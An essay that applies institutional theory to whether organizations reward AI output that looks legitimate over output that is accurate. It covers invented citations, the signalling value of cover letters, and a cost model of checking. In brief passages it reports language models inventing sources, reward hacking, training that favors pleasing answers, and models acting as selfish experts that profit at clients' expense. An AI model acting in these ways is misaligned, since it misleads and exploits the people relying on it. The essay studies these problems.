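# Will organizations reward AI that produces legitimacy rather than accuracy?

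## What does institutional theory say about appearance and function?

In 2025 an Australian government department accepted and published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited nonexistent academic works. An outside academic noticed the invented references only after publication, and Deloitte then disclosed that its staff had used a language model in preparing it.

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that an AI model produces the same way as a true one. Engineers can treat hallucinations as a technical fault and try to reduce them, but the people who commission and approve AI output also affect what happens to it. The question here is whether their organizations prefer, and pay for, output that looks right over output that someone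 has checked.

Institutional theory, a branch of the sociology of organizations that took its modern form in the late 1970s, holds that organizations often adopt practices because others regard them as proper, whether or not the practices work. Its central term is legitimacy. An organization has legitimacy when those it depends on (funders, customers, regulators, courts, its own staff) judge its conduct to be proper. Calling an organization legitimate in this sense does not imply moral approval. A piece of work is accurate if its claims are true and its sources exist and contain what the author attributes to them. Plausible output is work that has the form and tone its audience expects, whether or not its content is true. Most plausible output is probably accurate too, but a reader cannot tell from the form alone.

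### The argument of 1977

The founding statement of institutional theory is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977). They disputed the older view that formal structure (the organization chart, the departments, the written policies) exists because it coordinates work efficiently. Researchers had repeatedly found that staff broke the rules, managers announced decisions that nobody carried out, and evaluation systems were too vague to control anything. If formal structure does so little to steer the work, something else must explain why organizations have so much of it.

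Meyer and Rowan's explanation starts from what they call rationalized myths. These are shared prescriptions that present a social purpose as a technical one and specify, in impersonal, rule-like terms, the right means of pursuing it. They need not be false. No single organization can decide whether a prescription holds, so people take it for granted without evaluating its effects. Professions, accounting methods, safety programs and research departments all work this way. A company that wants to be seen as hiring fairly sets up a personnel department because well-run companies are expected to have one.

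An organization that conforms to these prescriptions gains an acceptable account of itself, which protects it from questions. One that leaves them out can be accused of negligence. Meyer and Rowan give the example of the No Smoking sign, which a building's owner needs to avoid that accusation whether or not anyone enforces it. Conformity also brings in resources, because lenders, donors and government agencies are more willing to support an organization they recognize as properly run. Meyer and Rowan therefore propose that organizations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure increase their resources and their chances of survival, regardless of how efficiently they produce anything.

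In an example close to this report's question, Meyer and Rowan describe how it became useful for organizations to employ economists and commission econometric analyses once economics was an established profession. They remark that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes these analyses, but that the analyses still help justify the organization's plans to investors, customers and staff. A manager whose plan has failed can also point to them as proof that the procedure was prudent. For both uses, the analysis has to resemble the kind a careful manager would order, but it doesn't have to be correct.

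Conformity can interfere with the work, though, because the approved rules are general and may not fit a particular case. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a given classroom. The rules also contradict one another, since they come from different parts of society. An organization could refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its structure does not fit its work, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan think it would lose either support or credibility in each case. Organizations instead practice decoupling, which means letting what they do differ from what they formally say or adopt. Managers delegate to professionals and stop supervising them closely. Organizations also make their goals vague and pay less attention to data on results. Hospitals, for example, count patients treated and try to ignore cure rates.

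In Meyer and Rowan's account, "a logic of confidence and good faith" holds a decoupled organization together and takes the place of inspection. People assume that their colleagues are competent and are doing their jobs. Inspection implies that someone might not be, and it may also put failures on record, so organizations keep it to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments also accept credentials and categories at face value, partly because a stable relationship with an organization is easier to maintain than control over it.

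This may be the step in the argument that matters most for AI output. Nobody wants an invented reference, but it goes undetected because checking a respected firm's footnotes would be odd and slightly insulting, and it isn't anyone's job.

Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence they describe is "in no way fraudulent", and that people who commit themselves to the official picture also commit to making things work backstage. A hospital that does not publish cure rates, for example, may still have doctors who care a great deal about curing people. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall.

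### How proper forms spread

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of bureaucratization. They described three pressures that make organizations in a field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies with power over an organization, such as a government that funds or regulates it. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training and idea of good practice from one employer to the next.

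Several pressures to conform can act on one organization at once. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, New York's public television station, which the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell observed in person. The station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so its managers had reason not to upset critics in Washington. Its industry was also professionalizing, with staff moving between employers and stations copying one another in uncertain times. Consultants advised WNET to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compare consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, who planted orchards across the American frontier, because they spread a few organizational models over the whole country. In this case, consultants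 both sell reports and teach their clients what a proper organization looks like.

### Information that nobody uses

Reports, forecasts and analyses are a special case because their official purpose is to inform a decision. Under standard rational choice theory, a decision-maker should seek information only when its precision, relevance and reliability justify its cost. Martha Feldman and James March observed in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981) that organizations do not behave this way. According to a summary of their argument on the management blog Eight to Late (2012), decision-makers may spend considerable time and effort gathering information and then ignore it when deciding. Gathering information has a symbolic role because it signals that the decision-maker is competent, and the volume of information is the measure of that competence.

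If that is right, information can be worth paying for either because it helps an organization decide or because it shows that the organization sought information, and errors matter very differently in the two cases. A wrong figure in a forecast that sets next month's production will cost money next month. If the same figure is in a report kept only to show that someone commissioned it, the error does no harm until a critic reads the report. Feldman and March do not claim that all information serves this second purpose, and the proportion surely varies a good deal between organizations and decisions.

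*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) later revised the theory to cover organizations that do what they say. Bromley and Powell argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to bring practice into line with policy. They think researchers who look only for a gap between policy and practice miss a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. In this "means-ends decoupling," an organization carries out a practice that has little connection to the goal it is meant to serve. This happens where the link between activity and result is hard to see. The organization still tries to monitor the activity, and Bromley and Powell expect its internal structure to become more complex, its reforms to continue without end, and its resources to shift away from its core goals.

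The difference matters for AI. Suppose a firm requires a human to review every AI-written draft. If the reviewers approve drafts without opening them, the firm isn't following its policy, and an auditor can find that out by interviewing them. If they read every draft carefully and correct the tone and layout but never look up a source, the firm is following its policy, yet any references the AI invented still go out. An auditor who asks whether the reviews took place will be told, correctly, that they did. Research on corporate social responsibility has a similar problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers to study what companies' programs do for the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out.

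### Where accuracy should matter

Accuracy can still bring rewards under institutional theory, depending on an organization's environment. Richard Scott and John Meyer distinguished two kinds of environment in 1983, a distinction Scott (1987) repeats in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*. In a technical environment, organizations exchange a product or service in a market that rewards them for controlling the work effectively and efficiently. In an institutional environment, organizations must conform to elaborate rules and requirements to receive support and legitimacy. Most organizations face both.

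Meyer and Rowan compare car makers with schools. Customers and governments can inspect and judge each car, and even discredit it in law, but nobody can discredit a high school graduate as easily. Meyer and Rowan place some large defense contractors closer to schools than to car makers, because a government may pay them for following the agreed procedures even when the product is ineffective. Powell (2023) made the condition explicit in a lecture that summarized the 1983 paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* in 75 words and shared its title. He said that where competition is fierce and selection on performance is intense, competition and selection make organizations in the same niche grow alike. Where selection is less intense, coercive, mimetic and normative pressures come into play, and mimetic pressure does so particularly when success is ambiguous or unpredictable.

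Applied to AI, institutional theory predicts that accuracy should matter where the user of the output soon finds out whether it was right and bears the loss if it was wrong, as with software that has to run or a delivery route that a driver has to follow. Plausible output should do well where results arrive late, are mixed with the effects of many other causes, or never arrive, as with a strategy report or a written justification for a decision already made. These cases differ partly in how much time and money it takes to check whether the work is accurate, and partly in whether anyone who could check would gain by doing so.

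Many documents are judged on both appearance and performance. A bank's risk model has to satisfy a supervisor, who may look mostly at its documentation, and it also has to keep the bank from losing money. The way a type of work is judged can also change. Meyer and Rowan warn against inferring how an organization is judged from the technical nature of its product, because organizations and their audiences keep redefining what the product is. By their account, American schools once gave rather specific training that outsiders judged by strict standards of efficiency, but moved to vaguely defined services that outsiders judge by certificates. Redefinition can also make standards clearer. For example, a client who starts checking the references in every report is judging reports somewhat more by their accuracy.

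### A test on American cities

The best-known early test of the theory concerns civil service reform, which replaced patronage (city jobs for political supporters) with formal hiring procedures and protections for employees. In a 1983 study, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker traced the reform's spread through a set of American municipal governments between 1880 and 1935, using each city's characteristics to predict whether it would adopt the reform. If cities adopt it to solve a problem they have, the cities with that problem should be the ones that adopt, but if they adopt it because every respectable city now has a civil service, local characteristics should no longer predict adoption.

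The results fit a change, around 1915, from adopting civil service reform to solve problems to adopting it for legitimacy. In Scott's summary, city characteristics predicted early adoption, but later more and more cities adopted the reform regardless of their demographic or political makeup. According to Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, advocates at first justified the reform as a cure for boss rule and corruption, and later as a required part of modern, efficient government. Even the early phase was not purely about solving public problems. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, note that many advocates came from elite families who had lost their traditional hold on local office to immigrant-dominated political machines.

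The design is clever, but the study did not measure legitimacy in the late-adopting cities. It inferred legitimacy because other factors had stopped predicting adoption. That could also have happened for other reasons, for instance because the cities still without a civil service differed in ways that nobody had recorded.

*Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, a later study of the same reform, reports that city and state factors largely determined when and where reform came across 252 cities between 1900 and 1940. These factors included a city's size, its region, its share of foreign-born residents, the length of officials' terms, and whether the state had its own merit system. This makes it harder to believe that late adopters acted without regard to local politics, though it does not flatly contradict the 1983 result. A single analysis over forty years can find strong local effects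 even if they faded toward the end, and a state merit system looks like one of the outside pressures that institutional theorists have in mind.

There is also evidence that the reform changed how cities spent money. *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth* finds that, with differences between cities and between years held constant, adopting a civil service raised the share of city spending that went to roads and sewers, which take years to produce benefits. A city that adopted late, without a particular patronage problem, may have been copying a practice that worked, whether or not its leaders knew that it did.

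### Objections to the theory

The measurement problem extends beyond this one study. Zucker points out that earlier versions of the theory were circular because they used persistence both to define an institution and as evidence that one existed. She lists the indicators researchers use for the newer versions and gives a rival interpretation of each. Low failure rates among conforming organizations might reflect the power of those organizations and of elites. Similarity might be simple imitation, and decoupling might mean only that nobody was ever committed to the policy. In her hospital example, a hospital without accreditation is unlikely to attract top physicians and cannot receive state funds, so one can say that it lacks legitimacy or, more plainly, that it lacks money and doctors. Powell concedes a version of this point about his own paper, remarking that coercive pressure sounds like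 resource dependence, a rival theory in which organizations comply with whoever controls what they need.

Researchers who study AI face the same problem. When a client has paid for a polished report with false references, the polish may not be the reason it paid. The client might have wanted the firm's data or a fast result, or it might have expected accuracy and not gotten it. To show that the client paid for legitimacy, researchers would need to measure separately how proper the report seemed to the people who approved it, before anyone knew of the errors.

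Tolbert and Zucker raise a further difficulty, which is that late adopters may be learning from earlier ones. Inventing a new structure is expensive, and so is adopting an unsuitable one, so a sensible organization watches what happens to others it considers similar. They connect this to economists' models of sequential choice, in which each decision-maker combines a private judgment with what earlier decision-makers did. As a choice becomes more widespread, it looks better and the private judgment counts for less. A company that buys the AI tool its competitors use may be drawing on their experience, which is a good reason to buy it. But if each buyer relies on earlier buyers, very few of them may have tested the tool.

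They also identify what they call "an unanswered riddle", which is how a structure that is merely a symbol keeps its symbolic value when it is widely known to have little effect on what people do. In 1994 they could find no research establishing that organizations regularly decouple structure from work, or comparing the cost of symbolic structures with the resources they bring in. The riddle also applies to AI text. Once readers know that a language model can write a fluent report with invented sources, fluency ought to be worth less as a sign of care. Following the logic of confidence, it may keep its value because the audience needs the document for its own files and so gains nothing by looking too closely. This is a conjecture, and it would hold only for some audiences.

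Finally, legitimacy and accuracy can go together, because some audiences regard checking as proper. A newspaper with a fact-checking desk, or a laboratory that has to let others repeat its measurements, would lose legitimacy if it stopped checking. Meyer and Rowan say that inspection and evaluation are institutionalized practices that even the most ceremonial organization has to perform in some form. The theory therefore predicts that organizations supply what their audiences reward, not that they always favor appearance. When an audience doesn't look past appearance, organizations will mostly supply only that. When an audience demands checking, the worry becomes the one Bromley and Powell describe, that people carry out the checks faithfully but the checks catch little.

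### Errors, rewards and spread

Discussions of AI in organizations tend to conflate claims that need different evidence. One is that people using language models produce work that looks finished but contains false content. A single documented case is enough to establish that this happens, though not how often. Another is that organizations reward such work, meaning that people who produce it do better in fees, approval or promotion than people who spend extra time checking. A published scandal is poor evidence for this second claim, because the reward has usually just stopped by then.

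The remaining claim is that the reward makes plausible errors more common. This requires selection pressure, meaning a difference in reward that leads people to keep, buy or copy one kind of output, supplier or model more often, so that it becomes more common over time. Organizations could reward unchecked work for years without creating this pressure, for example if checked work earned just as much, or if the people giving the rewards didn't influence which tools anyone used next.

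In 1977, Meyer and Rowan proposed testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, and whether this tendency is stronger in societies where such projections are an established practice. If the projections were written by AI and half contained errors that a loan officer could find in an hour, the same experiment would measure how much the appearance of analysis affects lending and how much accuracy adds. Evidence about spread has to follow organizations over time, as the civil service study did. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this literature, notes that many researchers reversed the causal link, treating similarity among organizations as a cause of diffusion when in the original theory it was a result. Finding that many firms now produce similar smooth, lightly checked AI text would not show whether rewards had spread it or the firms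 had all simply bought the same software.

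## Why might AI be well suited to producing legitimacy?

Much of the writing people do in organizations is meant to meet an expectation more than to inform anyone. The sociologist Marion Fourcade and the political scientist Henry Farrell call such writing ritual in *Large language models will upend human rituals* (2024), an essay for The Economist. Their examples include reference letters, mandatory statements, end-of-year reports and annual performance reviews. People perform these rituals, even ones they privately find silly, partly to show that they know the rules and expect others to keep them.

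Fourcade and Farrell argue that language models are much better than people at producing ritual language. Many rituals depend on clichés because their language exists to keep everyone aligned on the same rules and norms. They say that when the Republican National Committee asked job applicants whether the 2020 election had been stolen, it wanted a show of loyalty, not the applicants' view of the evidence. A language model can supply the expected phrases and vary them to fit the occasion. Fourcade and Farrell quote the writer Dan Davies, who says that models tend to produce "maximally unsurprising outcomes".

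Farrell's (2024) blog post *There's a killer app for Large Language Models* describes a friend whose employer requires statements on diversity, equity and inclusion. The friend spent hours writing a thoughtful statement, then had ChatGPT generate another. The friend submitted the first one but suspected that the organization would have preferred ChatGPT's bland version, which fit the expected form better. This is one person's guess, since the organization never saw both statements.

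### Convergence on the expected answer

Farrell connects this to an idea from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students how they would meet someone in New York City on a given day with no agreed time or place and no way to communicate. They tended to pick Grand Central Station at midday. Other places would work as well, but each person expects the other to think of Grand Central and to expect the same of them. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. While experimenting with ChatGPT, Farrell noticed that it is very good at finding Schelling points, even for problems that are unlikely to have been in its training data.

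Grand Central is the right place to meet only because people expect each other to choose it. A citation also has to refer to a real paper, and combining the most expected title on hospital funding with the most expected author may produce a paper that nobody wrote. A model can therefore be excellent at meeting expectations and still invent sources, and training that favors pleasing answers may make this worse.

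In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggest that officials could ask a model how a general goal applies to a case the goal's drafters never considered, such as how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to making ball bearings. But the model might give officials very different answers depending on how they word the question, and some would choose their wording to get the answer they want. That would weaken the coordination that makes a Schelling point useful. They also expect that relying heavily on models could help an organization coordinate but make it worse at noticing problems that don't fit its official picture.

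### Rituals that also produce knowledge

Reference letters, performance reviews and academic peer review are rituals, but they can also produce judgments that people use. Fourcade and Farrell worry that models will separate these rituals from the knowledge they are supposed to generate, which Bromley and Powell would call means-ends decoupling. For example, employees would get their performance reviews on schedule without a manager having thought about how they were doing.

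Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, is more hopeful about AI in peer review. Farrell quotes him on experiments in which 82.4% of scientists found AI reviews more useful than at least some of the human reviews they had received on a paper. Being more useful than some human reviews is a fairly low bar, since a paper usually gets several and one of them may be careless. Mollick also cites work showing that AI was reasonably good at spotting errors, though not yet as good as people. But he worries about a publishing system in which AI reviews papers that AI wrote.

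Farrell replies that models are likely to be terrible at identifying innovative work. He wrote this in 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the objection is now weaker. He also argues that peer review and similar systems work because people see them as legitimate, and that people see them that way because they assume the assessor took care. This objection doesn't depend on how good the models are. Fourcade and Farrell make the same point about employees, who may accept a bad evaluation if they think their manager worked hard on it, but not if they suspect the manager left it to an algorithm. If that is right, an AI review could be more accurate than a human one and still be less legitimate.

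### Writing as proof of effort

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) argues that when writing becomes easy, readers lose a form of "mental proof", an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind, such as that the person cares about something or understands it. People need such proofs when they have reasons to lie and cannot rely on reputation or enforcement.

Some mental proofs work as costly signals, an idea that the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973. An action is good evidence of a quality if it is worthwhile only for people who have that quality. Suppose sending a tailored cover letter is worth $100 to any applicant. Writing it takes a suitable applicant $60 worth of effort and an unsuitable one, who has to research an unfamiliar field, $140 worth. Only suitable applicants will write one, so the employer can rely on it as evidence of suitability.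 If a model writes the letter with almost no effort from the applicant, everyone sends one and the employer learns nothing from receiving it.

If the model only halves the costs, to $30 and $70, both applicants will still write for a $100 prize. The letter would distinguish them only if the prize were worth between $30 and $70. Wojtowicz and DeDeo conclude that a signal can remain partly informative when AI makes it cheaper, but only when the stakes are lower.

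Other mental proofs demonstrate knowledge, because the action would be very hard to perform without it. A sincere apology has to show that the offender understands what went wrong and, through the effort it takes, that the offender values the relationship. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite a 2023 study by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, who found that people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to fix spelling or grammar did not have these effects.

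Organizations may not keep rewarding AI for producing legitimacy. If anyone can produce the proper form without effort, the form no longer shows competence or care, and audiences have a reason to look for something harder to fake.

However, some proper forms never served as proof of effort. Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking sign protects a building's owner just by being there, however little work went into it. Many mandatory notices probably work the same way. A performance review or a consultant's analysis owes more of its standing to the work readers assume went into it. As text becomes easier to produce, reviews and analyses should therefore lose much more value than notices.

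### What employers did when cover letters became cheap

The best evidence on whether audiences adjust comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a language model to measure how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to the posting. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26 (bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250). Afterward, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job.

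Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used some 5 million cover letters to study the same site's launch of a tool that writes them with one click. After the launch in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation between hearing back and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past work on the site, rose by 22%. The change appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. It also affected letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters those were.

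These employers did move to a signal that is harder to fake, but it may not have been more informative. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' observable characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals used to reveal. In their simulation of a market where proposals carry no information, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the tool's launch, but they call that result preliminary. They also note that relying on reputation may favor established workers over newcomers. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expected a similar problem. In their example, a student without access to a working accreditation system could once win a professor's attention with a thoughtful email, but now has no easy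 way to stand out.

Experiments on hiring offer similar evidence. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, Columbia Business School reported in 2025. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters without bringing applicants more interviews, because the improvements were in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued high-quality human letters more.

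Employers have a good reason to notice that cover letters have stopped being informative, because hiring a bad programmer hurts them. A manager who commissions a strategy report to justify a decision already made may have no such reason to notice that the report is uninformative. The evidence from hiring therefore applies best to audiences that lose something when they are fooled.

### Trust in work that people know or suspect is AI-written

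Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how admitting to AI use affects trust. Trust fell every time, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people added that a human had reviewed the output. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so people have a reason to keep quiet unless they expect to be caught, in which case they do better to disclose.

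Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy in the institutional sense. In their experiment with written scenarios, disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, then made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic, which lowered trust. Any part of the penalty that comes from AI use being unusual should shrink as AI use becomes normal. The doubts about commitment resemble the lost proof of effort that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, and they might last longer.

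Suspicion of AI use can reduce trust even without disclosure. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, cites research that found trust penalties when people believed that some texts were AI-written and others were not. Honest human writers can lose trust in such a setting too. Disclosure may sometimes help. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment on research abstracts in which disclosure resolved readers' suspicions and increased their trust. Readers gave the lowest quality and trust ratings to abstracts written entirely by a model, and the highest clarity ratings to abstracts written by people and edited by a model.

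These penalties do not show that readers are detecting errors. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which readers trusted news articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even though they judged the articles accurate and fair. Trust fell less when the articles disclosed their sources, which suggests that giving readers something to check can offset some of the loss.

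AI's polish can still persuade readers who don't know that AI was used. *Ghost Framing Theory* (Nyilasy, 2026) cites an investment fund's blind test in which 80% of 250 investors and 250 business owners found pitch decks by GPT-4 more convincing than human ones. Nyilasy expects that polish may become a weaker sign of a company's quality once every founder can have it. Investors also use AI to screen pitches, so one model may end up judging the polish that another produced.

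### Harder signals or more signatures

Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, uses DiMaggio and Powell's theory to predict a different outcome. Hua expects organizations to keep the memo, the formal email and the legal memorandum as marks of seriousness even when a model drafts them. Hua also expects organizations to build approval chains, documented checks and formal sign-offs around these forms, and to become more alike as they do. The practical question would then be who may approve a document and how much checking is enough, which is easier to settle than whether every claim in it is true. Hua does not test this prediction.

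Hua cites a survey of more than 1,100 professionals by Coman and Cardon (2025) that suggests where old forms might survive unharmed. About 83% of respondents saw a supervisor's message as sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with 40–52% when AI had done most of the writing. They tolerated AI in routine informational messages but objected to it in praise, feedback and encouragement, where the reader wants evidence that the sender made an effort.

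A sign-off could become a signal that is hard to fake if signers risk their job or license when a document turns out to be false, because people who haven't checked it would have a reason not to sign. If signers face no consequences, a signature is just another formality that is easy to produce. Schilke and Reimann's participants did not regain full trust when told that a human had reviewed the output, so an assurance of review alone may not persuade individual readers much. A regulator or auditor who needs a complete file might accept it anyway.

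Researchers could distinguish the two outcomes by giving the usual readers documents that look equally professional but differ in whether they carry a sign-off and whether their sources are sound. If readers now rely on signals that are harder to fake, approval should depend on the sources, the supplier's record or the answers to follow-up questions, and polish should matter less than it did before language models. If organizations have only added procedures, approval should depend on the sign-off, and in ordinary use signed documents should contain about as many errors as unsigned ones. An organization may well show the first pattern when it hires and the second when it files compliance documents.

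## When does an organization gain by leaving AI output unchecked?

An employer misled by a cover letter may end up with a bad programmer, but a company that files an inaccurate compliance document may face no consequences. A small model shows how such differences affect whether checking is worthwhile.

Suppose an organization has an AI-drafted report and can pay c to check it. Assume for now that a check catches every error. An unchecked report has a material error, meaning one that could change a decision or embarrass the organization, with probability e. If there is such an error, the organization acts on it with probability u and loses H. An outsider exposes it with probability d, and the organization then loses L. Checking pays when

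c < e(uH + dL)

In an invented example, a check costs $20,000 and one unchecked report in five has a material error (e = 0.2). Each error has a 1% chance of being acted on by the organization, which would cost it $1 million, and a 5% chance of being exposed by an outsider, which would cost it $300,000. An error therefore costs $10,000 + $15,000 = $25,000 on average, and the expected loss from an unchecked report is a fifth of that, or $5,000. This is less than the cost of the check, so the organization gains by not checking. The table shows how the numbers would have to change for checking to save money.

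| Change from the first case | Cost of checking | Expected loss if unchecked | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Chance of exposure (d) rises to 50% | $20,000 | $32,000 | Yes |
| Checking cost (c) falls to $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Chance of acting on the error (u) rises to 10% | $20,000 | $23,000 | Yes |
| d rises to 50% and the error rate (e) falls to 10% | $20,000 | $16,000 | No |

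A low u describes a document that nobody relies on, like the econometric analyses that Meyer and Rowan suspected nobody read. If u is zero, H drops out of the inequality, and the organization's only reason to check is the risk of exposure.

The last row shows that a more accurate AI can leave readers with more errors. With a 50% chance of exposure and an error rate of 20%, the organization checks every report, so readers see no errors. If the AI improves and only 10% of its reports have errors, the organization no longer gains by checking, and one in ten of the reports readers receive has errors.

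The inequality omits the value of having the report accepted, which may be why the organization wanted a report at all. If readers can't tell a checked report from an unchecked one, both bring the same approval, and that value cancels out. So an organization can want legitimacy very much and still have no reason to prefer unchecked work except that it is cheaper. If its audience can see that someone checked the report, and cares, the extra approval is a further benefit of checking.

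The cost of writing the report is missing too. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated misinformation, the cheapest models tested wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI fact-checker cost more than 20 cents. But 20 cents is very little to spend on a document that matters. The number of extra documents to check that cheap writing produces probably matters more than the price gap. Real penalties and the falling price of automated checks will change the other numbers.

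### When someone else bears the loss

The inequality treats the organization as a single decision-maker. In practice, the manager who commissions a report may get the credit when others accept it, while another department or the public bears H. In the case with a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $32,000. If the manager's department pays $20,000 for the check but would bear only half the loss, or $16,000, the manager skips the check, even though the organization as a whole would have gained $12,000 from it. The manager has even less reason to check if doing so might delay the report or undermine its conclusion.

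*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar conflict between a worker and an institution. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to the AI and check the result. In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. If doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort, giving it to the AI unchecked instead makes the worker 1.6 units better off and the institution 1.7 units worse off.

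Workers who are good at spotting AI errors would check the output because a little effort catches a lot, while those who are bad at it would gain too little from checking to bother. Huang and colleagues also find that a slight improvement in the AI can make a worker switch between handing over none of their tasks and all of them. Each extra task handed over brings the same gain or loss, so one of those two extremes is always best. The workers in this model are fully rational and know how reliable the AI is, so the institution's loss doesn't come from laziness or misplaced trust.

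Academic peer reviewers also do work that mostly benefits others. They could look up every reference in a submission, but they would have to do it on their own time. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a field report on submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. At least 50 of the 300 papers examined contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed.

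*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) expects the same conflict between firms and society. It argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people verify it, and that it will become "privately rational" for firms to deploy unverified AI while others bear much of the risk.

### Services that the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that buyers can inspect clothes before paying and can judge a wine after drinking it. But a car repair customer still worries after paying the bill, because the mechanic may have charged for work that was unnecessary or never done (Dulleck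 and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

Much consulting and legal advice is similar. A client that follows a bad strategy report may bear all of H without tracing the loss to the report, so the supplier faces little risk of being held responsible.

Clients may expect careless work and still buy it. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, uses a standard experimental market in which each client is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Solving either is worth 10 units to the client, but only the expert can tell which it is. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 units and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. If nothing holds experts to account, the theory predicts that selfish ones will always use the cheap treatment. Clients know this but will still pay 3 units, because a 50% chance of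 10 units is worth 5. Trade continues and the experts make a profit, but half the clients' problems remain unsolved. Giving every client the right treatment would create twice as much value in total.

People did better in the experiments than the theory predicts, mainly because human experts were more honest than it assumes. Efficiency rose when experts had to solve the client's problem, but not when clients could merely verify which treatment they had received. Language models acting as experts earned more than human experts, at the clients' expense. But when human experts could choose a model's goals and clients could see the choice, models given the goal of efficiency drew clients away from those given selfish goals. The models tested are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

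More competition may not solve the problem. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model a competitive credence-goods market in which every equilibrium involves fraud.

### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

An employer who wants accurate work can discourage it by accident. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. In the main version of their model, how burdensome the work is for a worker depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. A bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others, since time spent on them could have gone to earning the bonus. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect students'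 curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

A manager can quickly see whether a report is on time and in the house style, but checking whether its sources support its claims may take days. A bonus for prompt, well-presented reports therefore pulls effort away from checking sources, even though nobody wants false reports. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result on this effect to AI models. Scoring rules that reward guessing create a related problem in AI training.

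Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. They also find that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This supports employing separate fact-checkers on fixed pay, though the employer would still need a way to tell whether they were any good.

### How a preference becomes selection

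All this explains why an organization might prefer unchecked work. That preference will make unchecked work more common only if suppliers differ in how much they check, those differences last, and the suppliers that check less survive or spread more than the others.

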